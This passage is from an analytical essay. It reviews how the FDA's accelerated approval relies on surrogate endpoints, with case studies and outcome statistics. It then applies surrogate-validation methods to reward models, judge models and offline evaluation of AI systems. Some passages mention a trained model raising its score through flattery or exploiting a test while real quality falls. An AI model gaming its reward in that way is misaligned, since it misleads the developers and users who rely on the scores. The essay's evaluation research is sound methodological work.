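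In return, the company must run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients benefit. Some companies started these trials late or let them stall, and in December 2022 Congress gave the FDA more authority over them. The agency can now require a trial to be under way before it approves the drug, and set enrolment targets and completion dates. Companies must report progress about every 180 days, and the FDA must publish those reports, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. If a company doesn't pursue its trial diligently, the agency can use a faster procedure to withdraw the approval.

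In its January 2025 draft guidance, the FDA proposed to count a trial as under way if it has begun enrolling patients, has a suitably early completion date, and has made enough progress for the agency to expect it to finish on time. Otherwise, the FDA would generally refuse approval until the company met these conditions. The draft allows exceptions, such as for some very rare diseases. The FDA had still not published final guidance by May 2026 (Anbil, 2026, *Here's How FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway Has Evolved Since '24*).

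The agency has since moved toward more flexibility for rare diseases. In February 2026 it issued draft guidance on treatments tailored to individual patients (HHS, *FDA Launches Framework for Accelerating Development of Individualized Therapies for Ultra-Rare Diseases*, 2026). In October it announced a broader plan to "reimagine" how it regulates rare-disease drugs (Jensen, *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*, 2026).

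### Four approvals

| Drug and disease | Surrogate | Accelerated approval | Confirmatory result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avastin, breast cancer | Progression-free survival | February 2008 | Smaller delay in tumour growth, no gain in survival | FDA withdrew approval after 3.7 years |
| Makena, preterm birth | Births before 37 weeks | February 2011 | No effect on early births or newborns' health | FDA withdrew approval after 12.2 years |
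| Aduhelm, Alzheimer's disease | Amyloid plaque in the brain | June 2021 | None, because the company stopped the trial | Company announced the end of sales after 2.7 years |
| Elevidys, Duchenne muscular dystrophy | Micro-dystrophin in muscle | June 2023 | No significant gain on the main measure of movement | FDA gave full approval after one year, then narrowed it |

Genentech's drug Avastin (bevacizumab) was first approved in February 2004, for colorectal cancer. The case for using it against breast cancer came from the E2100 trial, in which adding it to the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel raised median progression-free survival from 5.8 to 11.3 months, BioWorld reported. Patients did not live significantly longer, but the FDA accepted the delay in tumour growth as grounds for approval. The agency made the approval conditional on the results of two further trials, AVADO and RIBBON1, which were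 already running.

In both trials, Avastin delayed tumour growth, but by much less than in E2100. The FDA's *Questions and Answers about Avastin* (2010) calls the delay small and says the drug did not prolong women's lives. The agency proposed withdrawal in December 2010. Genentech objected and obtained a two-day hearing the following June, where outside advisers voted 6–0 for withdrawal, according to ecancer's *FDA revokes Avastin approval for breast cancer patients*. Both trials had finished before the FDA proposed withdrawal, but its commissioner did not withdraw the approval until eleven months after the proposal, on November 18, 2011.

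The first estimate of Avastin's effect on the surrogate was probably also too high. The FDA's *BLA 125085 Avastin (bevacizumab) Withdraw Memo* says that the two later trials failed to confirm the size of the original benefit. A regulator who approves drugs after unusually good results should expect some of the effects to be smaller when researchers repeat the trials. The later trials combined Avastin with different chemotherapy drugs, which may explain some of the difference. But even the smaller delay they confirmed brought no detectable gain in survival.

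**Makena**, a synthetic hormone, was supposed to prevent preterm birth in women who had already had one. In a trial of 463 women published in 2003, about 37% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. Preterm babies are more likely to die or become seriously ill, so the FDA accepted fewer early births as a surrogate for healthier babies.

The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, enrolled 1,708 women, mostly outside the United States, and its results came out in 2019. Births before 35 weeks occurred in 11.0% of women on Makena and 11.5% on placebo. Among the babies, 5.6% in the Makena group and 5.0% in the placebo group died or had one of several serious complications. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing approval in 2020, and the manufacturer contested the proposal. Advisers voted 14–1 against the drug in 2022, and the agency withdrew approval in April 2023.

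Makena was withdrawn four years after the result of its confirmatory trial, PROLONG. Anbil cites it as a case in which withdrawal took more than a decade despite an apparent lack of efficacy, but that count includes the eight years before the result existed. Makena also isn't a case of a failed surrogate. The drug didn't prevent early births in PROLONG, so the trial couldn't test whether preventing them makes babies healthier. Either the original estimate of the drug's effect on early births was wrong, or it didn't apply to the lower-risk women in PROLONG.

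**Aduhelm** (aducanumab) removes plaques of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Many researchers think amyloid helps cause the disease, in which case removing it should slow the loss of memory and thinking. Biogen tested the drug in two trials of nearly identical design and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis suggested that neither would succeed. More complete data showed that patients on the high dose declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo in one trial, but slightly faster in the other.

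In November 2020 the FDA asked eleven advisers whether the favourable trial could serve as the primary evidence that Aduhelm worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain. The agency still approved the drug the following June, through accelerated approval, because it judged that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients. It had not asked the advisers about that argument. The drug reduced amyloid in both trials but only one had favourable results, which was a reason to doubt that removing amyloid helps patients.

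The FDA gave Biogen until 2030 to report a confirmatory trial of Aduhelm. In January 2024 the company announced that it would end the trial and stop selling the drug to put the money into other work. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, had paid for Aduhelm only within clinical trials, so few people were taking it. Nobody knows how the confirmatory trial would have turned out. Amyloid may still prove a useful surrogate, since lecanemab, a later drug that removes it, slowed decline in a large trial and won full approval in 2023.

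**Elevidys.** People with Duchenne muscular dystrophy lack working dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle, and gradually lose the ability to walk. Elevidys is a gene therapy that gives muscles a gene for making a shortened version, micro-dystrophin. The FDA accepted the amount of micro-dystrophin as a surrogate and approved the treatment in June 2023 for children aged 4 and 5 who could walk. Anbil reports that Peter Marks, the head of the responsible centre, approved it over the objections of several review teams. A weakness of this surrogate is that finding micro-dystrophin shows that the gene works, but not that the shortened protein protects muscle.

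The confirmatory trial, EMBARK, scored children on a standard set of movements after 52 weeks, and treated children did not score significantly better. Some secondary measures looked better, but FDA reviewers called them "exploratory" and possibly due to chance. In June 2024 the agency nevertheless gave full approval for patients aged 4 and over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who couldn't. In mid-2025 two patients in the second group died of liver failure. That November the FDA removed the approval for patients who can't walk, added its strongest warning to the label, and required an observational study of about 200 patients. This kind of study is useful for counting liver injuries, but without random assignment it is poorly suited to showing whether the treatment helps.

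### Failed surrogates and unfinished trials

A surrogate fails when a drug improves it without producing the expected benefit. Of the four drugs, Elevidys is the clearest example and Avastin is a partial one. Makena's effect on its surrogate did not replicate, and Aduhelm's maker abandoned the test of whether improving the surrogate produced the expected benefit.

Official withdrawals don't always show that a surrogate failed. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) examined 167 cancer approvals from 1992 to 2022, counting each approved use of a drug separately. By August 2024, companies or the FDA had withdrawn 31 of them: 12 for lack of benefit, 9 for missing confirmatory data, and 10 over concerns about safety, efficacy or both. At least the 9 withdrawals for missing data (29%) are not evidence for or against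 the surrogate.

The FDA approved Zepzelca (lurbinectedin) in June 2020 for small cell lung cancer that had grown during or after chemotherapy, because it shrank tumours in a trial with no comparison group. It withdrew that approval on September 30, 2026, after a trial called LAGOON did not show longer survival, as Attobrah (2026) reports in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*. Zepzelca remains approved for use with a second drug earlier in treatment. The first trial could not show whether Zepzelca shrank more tumours than the drugs patients would otherwise have received. If it did not shrink more, the lack of a survival gain is no evidence against tumour shrinkage as a surrogate.

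Among the 133 cancer approvals that Tibau, Cliff and colleagues could follow to full approval or withdrawal, 90 relied on a main trial without a comparison group, and 112 used the share of patients whose tumours shrank as the main endpoint. The median trial had 130 patients. Few tumours shrink without treatment, so a trial without a comparison group can give convincing evidence that a drug shrinks them, but it can't measure the drug's effect on survival.

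### The record for cancer drugs

Most accelerated approvals in recent years have been for cancer drugs. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) covers 46 of these approvals from 2013 to 2017, all with more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials showed that the drug lengthened survival or improved quality of life in 20 cases (43%). They had not shown either benefit in another 19, and the remaining 7 were still awaiting results after a median of 6.3 years.

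The FDA had by then converted 29 of the 46 to full approval, so at least 9 conversions were for drugs that had not shown either benefit. Ten approvals had been lost to withdrawal. For the wider group approved up to 2023, Liu and colleagues also recorded the evidence behind 48 conversions:

| Basis for full approval | Conversions |
|---|---|
| Overall survival | 19 |
| Progression-free survival | 21 |
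| Tumour shrinkage and how long it lasted | 5 |
| Tumour shrinkage alone | 2 |
| Approved despite a negative confirmatory trial | 1 |

So in 28 of the 48 cases, the confirming evidence was also a surrogate, either the same one or a different one. A second surrogate result can still add information if the trial is larger and has a comparison group. Progression-free survival may also matter to patients directly, if a growing tumour causes pain. But it doesn't show whether patients live longer or feel better, which is the question that accelerated approval postponed. In 30 cases the full approval also covered a different use, such as an earlier stage of treatment, so the confirming evidence did not always come from the patients for whom the FDA first approved the drug.

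A trial can also miss a real benefit. When patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug after their cancer grows, the two groups may live equally long even if the drug works. OncLive's *In 5-Year Span of FDA Accelerated Approvals in Cancer*, however, reports that the researchers cautioned they may have overestimated the benefit by relying on published survival and quality-of-life data.

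An earlier review, published by Bishal Gyawali and colleagues in 2019, covered 93 approvals from 1992 to 2017. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival for only 19. For another 39, they had confirmed an effect on a surrogate, using the original surrogate in 19 cases and a different one in 20. The success rate was lower partly because this count did not include improvements in quality of life and many of the trials were unfinished.

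The newest follow-up is only a little more favourable. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues studied 102 cancer approvals that the FDA had converted by August 2024. A third of the confirmatory trials (34) showed longer survival. Only 35 had published results on quality of life, and 14 of those showed an improvement.

Some failures were predictable from the first trial. Tibau, Cliff and colleagues rated the original evidence on a European scale of clinical benefit. Drugs with low ratings had 4.6 times the odds of later withdrawal, though the 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 14.3. Drugs aimed at tumours with a particular genetic change had about a quarter of other drugs' odds of withdrawal. This fits the idea that a surrogate is safer to rely on when the treatment acts on a known cause of the disease, as with HIV viral load.

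The FDA also relies on surrogates outside accelerated approval. Over the past two decades, most of its approvals of cancer drugs for adults were regular ones that extended existing drugs to new uses on surrogate evidence, according to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*. Those approvals don't carry the same duty to confirm a benefit as accelerated ones. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* covered 392 cancer approvals of both kinds from 2006 to 2023. Trials had shown longer survival for 32% and had tested for it without finding it for 28%. Another 33% had never been tested for it, and the remaining 7% were off the market.

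### The case for approving early

Even with a failure rate of around half, relying on surrogates can be justified, because some patients die waiting for confirmatory trials. Suppose a drug adds six months of life if its surrogate is right, but its side effects take away two months if the surrogate is wrong. Giving it to patients before the confirmatory trial then helps on average if the surrogate has more than a 25% chance of being right. If the side effects take away four months, the chance has to be above 40%. This is a good reason for the law to consider how severe the disease is and what other treatments exist, because a patient with no other treatment gives up less by trying the drug.

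Tibau, Hwang and colleagues estimate that the time gained is about three years for important drugs. One of the successes was imatinib, which greatly improved the outlook for people with chronic myeloid leukaemia. Anbil reports that pembrolizumab (Keytruda), an immunotherapy, received about 18 accelerated approvals for different uses between 2014 and early 2024. By February 2024, the FDA had converted 14 of them to full approval, in a median of 2.6 years, and two had been withdrawn.

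In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) examined 90 cancer approvals from 2012 to 2020. They estimated how many Medicare patients started each drug before the FDA converted or withdrew the approval, or before the end of 2020. They then used survival in the clinical trials to estimate how much longer, in total, those patients lived than they would have on the comparison treatment.

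In total, 178,708 patients gained 76,164 years of life, an average of about five months each. But three of the 90 approvals, two for lung cancer and one for melanoma, accounted for 68% of the gain. Almost half produced no gain, and four produced an estimated loss. About 17% of patients received a drug for a use that later lost its approval. Medicare spent an additional $20.1 billion, or $263,371 per year of life gained, well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that US analysts usually consider good value.

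The estimate could be wrong in either direction. When insurance claims didn't show which approved use a patient had received, the researchers assigned it to the one that lengthened life, which raises the total. When no survival data existed, they assumed no gain, which lowers it. They also assumed that without accelerated approval, each drug would have arrived on the date its approval was converted. A company that couldn't sell its drug until the trial ended might have finished the trial sooner, in which case early access gained patients less time than the researchers estimated.

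Both sides of the argument can accept these figures. Some patients with melanoma gained years of life that a stricter regulator would have denied them, and a few very good drugs can justify approving many useless ones. But the total cost of a useless drug rises with every month it stays on sale. In one alternative calculation, Naci and colleagues limited early access to 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, and Medicare's cost per year of life gained fell by about a third, to $178,728. Early access conflicts less with certainty about a drug's benefit if companies finish these trials promptly.

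### What happened to the pressure for confirmation

Before approval, a company needs evidence to sell its drug. Afterwards it already has the sales, and a confirmatory trial can only preserve the approval or end it. Patients also have less reason to enrol, because they can get the drug from a doctor without risking a placebo. The FDA acknowledges in draft guidance that approval can make it harder to recruit and keep participants, especially when the trial studies the same kind of patient the drug is approved for. It says it may require companies to finish enrolment before approval in difficult cases.

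The timing of past trials fits this account. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues found that full approval took a median of 2.8 years when a confirmatory trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval, compared with 5.6 years when one wasn't. Tibau, Cliff and colleagues report corresponding figures of 3.8 and 7.3 years for approvals that ended in withdrawal. Trials that start earlier tend to finish earlier, and companies may start sooner on drugs they have confidence in, so lost pressure doesn't explain the whole gap, though patients take the same risk whatever the reason for the delay.

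Slow confirmation also suggests that a drug may not lengthen survival. Drugs that turned out to lengthen survival reached full approval in a median of 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 years for the others. This may be partly because large benefits show up quickly in trials, so a long wait doesn't prove that the company was stalling.

The same loss of urgency affects required studies that don't involve surrogates. When the FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, in 2021, it ordered a safety study of 300 patients. By autumn 2025 the study had enrolled 21, according to *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026). In the meantime the agency had identified dozens of cases in which the drug had possibly or probably caused liver damage, one of the side effects the study was meant to evaluate.

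Withdrawals of accelerated cancer approvals came in bursts. The FDA's list, *Withdrawn*, shows none in the programme's first 19 years, six between November 2011 and October 2013, none for more than six years after that, and 25 between February 2020 and November 2024. Some of those 25 had stood for about a decade. More drugs had entered the programme by then, so more failures were likely, but the FDA had also begun pressing companies to withdraw approvals. *Industry-wide accelerated approval review yields four withdrawals* (Mezher, 2021) reports that four large companies gave up approvals in late 2020 and early 2021 during a review by the FDA's cancer office. Pink Sheet's *Two Years In US Accelerated Approval Withdrawals* counts 20 voluntary withdrawals over two years and attributes most to that effort. The FDA secured these withdrawals before Congress gave it the new powers, which suggests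 that it could have acted sooner.

Withdrawal seems to have become faster. Liu and colleagues report that the time from accelerated approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years over their study period. Part of this fall is probably an artefact, because a drug approved in 2017 had been on sale for only about six years when the study ended and couldn't have shown a longer delay. The time to full approval rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years. This rise is more likely to be real, because the shorter follow-up of recent drugs would tend to hide it.

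Doctors sometimes cut back on a drug before the FDA acts. In *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, Craven (2025) describes research showing that use of the affected cancer drugs declined after a negative confirmatory trial. Doctors could have kept prescribing these drugs because they were still on sale for other diseases. A clear result therefore protects some patients even when withdrawal is slow, but only if someone finishes the trial.

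The 2022 law moves the demand for confirmation earlier, to when the company still needs something from the FDA. Its effect is hard to judge so far because cancer drugs take a median of about three years to go from accelerated approval to a verified benefit, and the agency published its draft test of whether a trial is under way only in January 2025. The law also can't make the FDA act on a bad result. When Elevidys missed the clear main endpoint of EMBARK, a finished trial, the agency could have withdrawn the treatment or left it on accelerated approval, but it granted full approval.

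## Applying surrogate validation to training rewards

Comparing a model trained with a new method to one trained with the old method is much like running a clinical trial, and the clinical terms apply here too.

| Clinical trials | Model development |
|---|---|
| Treatment | A change to training, or to the system around the model |
| Patient | One response to one prompt |
| Surrogate endpoint | Reward or test score |
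| True outcome | Quality as users or experts find it |
| Individual-level association | A judge model and people agree about single responses |
| Trial-level association | Changes that raise the score more also raise quality more |

When developers report that a judge model agrees with people on, say, 85% of responses, they are giving individual-level evidence. It doesn't show that changes which raise the judge's scores will also raise quality. A judge might pick the better of two answers of similar length but still overrate long ones. A change that made every answer longer would then score well even if readers disliked it.

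### Accurate reward models and the models they train

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the model it trains the "proxy gap". To measure it, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained nine copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model identically except for the reward model. Users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes on the results. A reward model's accuracy at predicting human preferences correlated at about 0.77 with the rating of the model it trained. Scores on RewardBench, an established test of reward models, correlated negatively with that rating. Four of the nine trained models rated slightly below the model they started from, though within the margin of error.

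With only nine runs, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 is about 0.22 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures of accuracy, so the best one will look better than it is.

A reward model that is good at selecting responses may not be good for training. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses. The reward models' scores on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks. The relation was much weaker in 17 reinforcement learning runs. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good models, and some of the top scorers produced poor ones because they were built on a different model from the one being trained.

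Measures other than accuracy may better predict training results. *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.37 between a judge's accuracy and the performance of models trained with it, but 0.95 for a measure that also accounts for the judge's reasons. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that the variance of a reward model's scores strongly predicted how much the reward rose in training, while accuracy alone sometimes did not. This fits the earlier point that a reward that varies little has little influence.

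### When a score can replace a live test

Companies often test a change with an A/B test, which randomly shows some users the old version and others the new one. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) examines which changes a team could release based on an offline score, without an A/B test. The answer depends on the trial-level association, which Schultzberg proves is logically independent of Prentice's criterion.

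For the first half of the proof, suppose each change raises the score by δ, which is 1 or 2 points. Within each test, the outcome for users depends only on the score, so Prentice's criterion holds. But each point adds c/δ to that outcome, where c is +1 for half of the changes at each value of δ and −1 for the other half. The total effect on users is δ × c/δ = c, so a rise in the score is as likely to accompany harm as benefit. Something similar could happen if a helpfulness score rose because of clearer explanations after one change and flattery after another.

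Suppose each change raises the score and the outcome by the same amount, and the remaining variation in the score is unrelated to the remaining variation in the outcome. The effect on the score then predicts the effect on the outcome perfectly. But Prentice's criterion fails, because the score is only a noisy measure of the change's effect, so knowing which version a user had helps predict the outcome even when the score is known.

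More human labels on single responses therefore can't settle the matter. A team needs a record of past changes with both effects measured.

**Correcting for noise.** Both measurements contain error, because a test has a limited number of tasks and an A/B test a limited number of users. If the errors are unrelated, they make the association look weaker than it is:

observed R² = κ_S × κ_Y × true R²

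Each κ is the share of the observed variance that reflects real differences between changes. In Schultzberg's example, the true effects on the score have a variance of 4 and the errors add 1, so κ_S is 4/5 = 0.8. The true effects on users have a variance of 0.09 and the errors add another 0.09, so κ_Y is 0.5. If the true R² is 0.6, the observed R² is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

The correction subtracts the error variances, which teams can estimate from their sample sizes, and leaves the covariance unchanged. Here, dividing the squared covariance, 0.216, by the product of the observed variances (5 × 0.18) gives an R² of 0.24, and dividing it by the product of the corrected variances (4 × 0.09) gives 0.6. In the cancer screening trials, the errors were correlated and made a worthless surrogate look better. The same can happen here if a team scores the same conversations that supply the A/B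 result. In a simulation where the errors had a correlation of 0.5, a true R² of 0.6 came out as 0.98 after the correction.

**The rule.** Schultzberg's rule releases a change if the chance that it fails to help users is at most 10%, stops it if the chance that it helps is at most 10%, and otherwise sends it to an A/B test. If effects follow a normal distribution, the example gives

predicted effect on users = 0.05 + 0.093 × (change in score − 0.5)

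with a standard deviation of 0.216 around the prediction. For a 90% chance of a benefit, the prediction must be at least 1.28 × 0.216 = 0.277, which takes a rise in the score of 2.94 points. This is the surrogate threshold effect from clinical research. The rule stops changes that score below −3.02. It releases 14% of changes and stops 6%, so even a surrogate with an R² of 0.6 replaces only a fifth of the A/B tests.

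A team also has to estimate these numbers from its own record of past changes. In simulations with 100 past changes and a 5% limit on harmful releases, the average rate of harmful releases was 3.3%, but a fifth of the simulated records produced a rule that exceeded the limit.

The past changes must also resemble the next one. Schultzberg constructs an example in which two kinds of change each have an R² of zero, but pooling them gives an R² of 0.81. This can happen if, for example, new models usually raise both the score and user satisfaction while prompt edits usually lower both. The score then helps distinguish new models from prompt edits, but not good new models from bad ones. A benchmark that correctly ranks several generations of models may have the same weakness.

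**A judge may treat the versions differently.** Suppose it passes 90% of good responses and 5% of bad ones. A change raises the share of good responses from 63% to 65%, but the judge passes only 87% of the new version's good responses, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar.

old version: 0.63 × 0.90 + 0.37 × 0.05 = 58.55% pass

new version: 0.65 × 0.87 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 58.30% pass

A real gain of 2 points appears as a loss of 0.25. Adding more tasks makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. If the judge were equally accurate on both versions, the gain would appear as 1.7 points, which is too small but has the right sign. People have to label samples from both versions to detect the problem. This problem is a serious risk for training rewards because training changes the style of everything a model writes.

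### Two records of real changes

Schultzberg applied the method to 183 headline changes tested by Upworthy, a news site. A judge model rated how clearly each headline conveyed what readers would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. The association was weak, with a corrected R² of 0.023. Noise can't explain this, because both measurements were fairly precise (κ was 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks). The rule would have required a rise of 134 points to release a headline without a live test. Because the rating scale had only 100 points, every change went to a live test.

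A clear headline may get fewer clicks because it gives away the story, so the result is weak evidence about a judge designed to predict clicks. It does show that the rule falls back on live tests when a precise score doesn't predict the outcome.

The bank Nubank had a more encouraging result with an AI agent that answers customers' questions about card deliveries. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) compared ten new versions with the original. Versions that failed fewer of the judge models' checks had more satisfied customers. The best two cut failures by roughly 20 to 25 percentage points and raised a satisfaction score by 37 points.

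These ten changes weren't independent, because later versions kept the tools and fixes of earlier ones. Both measures may therefore have risen together because the agent was getting better in every way. The team also used the judges' scores to discard unpromising versions before live testing, so nobody knows whether customers would have liked them. Schultzberg shows that this kind of screening can badly distort the noise correction. In one example, a true R² of 0.6 comes out as 1 when the record contains only changes with above-average scores.

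### Audits after deployment

Once a team uses the rule, it no longer collects live results for the changes it releases or stops. If high scores stop predicting satisfied users, the remaining A/B tests may not reveal it, because they cover only changes with middling scores. Schultzberg proposes A/B testing a random share of the changes that pass. The test serves the same purpose as a confirmatory trial after accelerated approval, and it can run during the release without delaying it.

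In a simulation, large gains in the score began to come at users' expense partway through, as they would if developers had learned to exploit the test. Without audits, 31% of the released changes failed to help users, compared with a promised maximum of 10%. Monitoring the ordinary A/B tests detected the problem in 1.7% of runs, while auditing 40% of releases detected it in 96%, typically within three or four rounds of changes.

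*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes a cheaper check. The method uses a small sample of expensive labels to convert a judge's scores into estimates of quality, then tests on each new model whether the conversion still holds. With expensive labels on 5% of responses, it ranked pairs of models correctly 99% of the time at a fourteenth of the cost, and the check flagged a deliberately unhelpful model. The expensive labels came from GPT-5, though, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would predict human ratings.

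The choice of label matters even for single responses. *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans* (Weon and Kang, 2026) examined a score that uses the first 50 characters of each response to detect when one of two models refuses a request and the other doesn't. AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The score's AUC was 0.985 against a keyword label taken from the same 50 characters, but only 0.592 against a judge's reading of the whole response. The models tended to open with stock phrases, which determined both the score and the keyword label. The exact figures depend on contestable judgements about what counts as a refusal, but a more controlled experiment on factual questions found a similar gap for short openings.

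Information about the result can also contaminate a judge's scores. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents write tests for software bugs, and measured success with a bug fix that neither the agents nor the judges saw. Telling the main judge how an agent's test had performed on the faulty code raised the judge's AUC by 0.103, but a developer would already have had that information. Without it, the judge's score improved by 0.050 on a prediction based on the test result and cost. Four smaller judges added no detectable improvement. In joint training, a judge of writing that sees the verifier's verdict may similarly repeat it.

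A verifier can also seem to get worse because the model has improved. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, consider tasks with two requirements, such as a correct answer in a required format, and a checker for just one of them. If a developer audits the format checker by how well it separates successes from failures, even a perfect checker has an AUC of only

1 − q/2

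where q is the share of failures that have the right format. As the model masters the format, nearly all the remaining failures are wrong answers, which a format checker can't detect. On one set of maths responses, a perfect checker's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.52 during training.

A developer who reacts by retraining the checker on overall success can make it worse at its own task. In an experiment on software for analysing heart signals, this lowered checkers' AUC on their own task from 1.00 to between 0.52 and 0.91. Retraining on the correct labels, with examples from the original model mixed in, kept it at 1.00. Developers who recheck a verifier on the trained model's responses, as *No Free Checker* recommends, should therefore also keep the older failures.

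### A validation study for joint training

A study of joint training could follow Frick and colleagues' design with many more runs. It should start from a small model that already writes well, to test whether the model loses that ability. Every run would include the same amount of training on writing with a subjective reward. The researchers would vary how much maths and coding with a verifiable reward they added (four amounts) and how they combined the rewards (five methods, including training in stages). Repeating each combination with five random seeds would give 100 runs. Ten control runs would have no verifiable reward.

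Experts would compare each run's writing with a control run's response to the same prompt, without knowing which was which, and judge clarity, accuracy and originality separately. For each run, researchers would calculate the change in the training score and in each quality. Regressing the change in each quality on the change in score across runs would give a separate slope, R² and threshold for each quality, so the score might be a good surrogate for clarity but a poor one for originality. Researchers would also use the ratings to test for crowding out.

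The research above suggests several precautions. The scores and the expert ratings should use different prompts so that their errors are unrelated. Comparisons should use all ten controls, because relying on one unusually good control would make every other run look worse. To avoid the pooling problem, the researchers should check that the relation holds within each method of combining rewards.

The main cost is the experts' time. With 400 comparisons per run, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If true win rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, κ_Y is 25/(25 + 6.25) = 0.8, which is adequate. The study would need 40,000 comparisons in total, which at five minutes each and $60 an hour would take about 3,300 hours and cost $200,000. If a training run takes 100 hours on one graphics processor at $3 an hour, 110 runs add $33,000. These prices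 are rough assumptions, and specialists such as doctors would cost more. For a large model needing 10,000 processor-hours per run, the training alone would cost $3.3 million.

With 100 independent runs, a correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval of 0.58–0.79. But if the five runs of each combination gave nearly identical results, the study would effectively have only 20 independent runs, and the interval would widen to 0.37–0.87. Landesberg and Narayan's method could reduce the number of expert ratings needed, provided that the judge supplying the remaining ratings is not the one that supplied the reward.

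### How far the analogy holds

The biggest difference from medicine is that training adjusts the model toward the score at every update, whereas a drug compound stays the same throughout its trial, even if the company chose it partly for its effect on a surrogate. The nearest medical equivalent to training is a rule that gives each patient whichever treatment is expected to improve the surrogate most. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) points out that most criteria for surrogates were designed to evaluate a treatment's effect, and that a rule chosen to maximize the surrogate can leave the true outcome no better or make it worse.

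An association measured after light training may therefore disappear under heavier training, as the one between proxy and gold scores did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The proposed study could check for this by having experts also rate copies of the model saved early, midway and late in some runs. Its results would still not justify training longer than its longest run.

A company may also train only a handful of large models a year, each with new data and a new algorithm, so past runs may be a poor guide to the next. Results from small models may not transfer to large ones either. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, 2026) similarly conclude that nobody can verify language models as a substitute for human participants in A/B tests when the treatment is truly new, which is where the substitution would save the most.

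The true outcome may be in dispute, unlike whether a patient has died. Good readers disagree about a story, and users may prefer flattering advice to useful advice. Averaging the ratings would hide these disagreements, so a study should estimate the association separately for different groups of raters. Even expert ratings are a surrogate if the true outcome is whether the advice helped someone months later. Medicine has a milder version of this problem when it measures quality of life.

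In other respects, developers have an easier task than clinical researchers. They can repeat a run with a different random seed, assign reward mixes at random and go back to an earlier copy of the model if something goes wrong. They can train a model on a flawed reward to test whether their validation method detects the flaw, whereas a similar experiment on patients would be unethical. They can also give the same prompts to two versions of a model and find the prompts where the score rose but the quality fell. Principal surrogacy calls for this kind of comparison, but clinical researchers can't observe the same patient both with and without a treatment.
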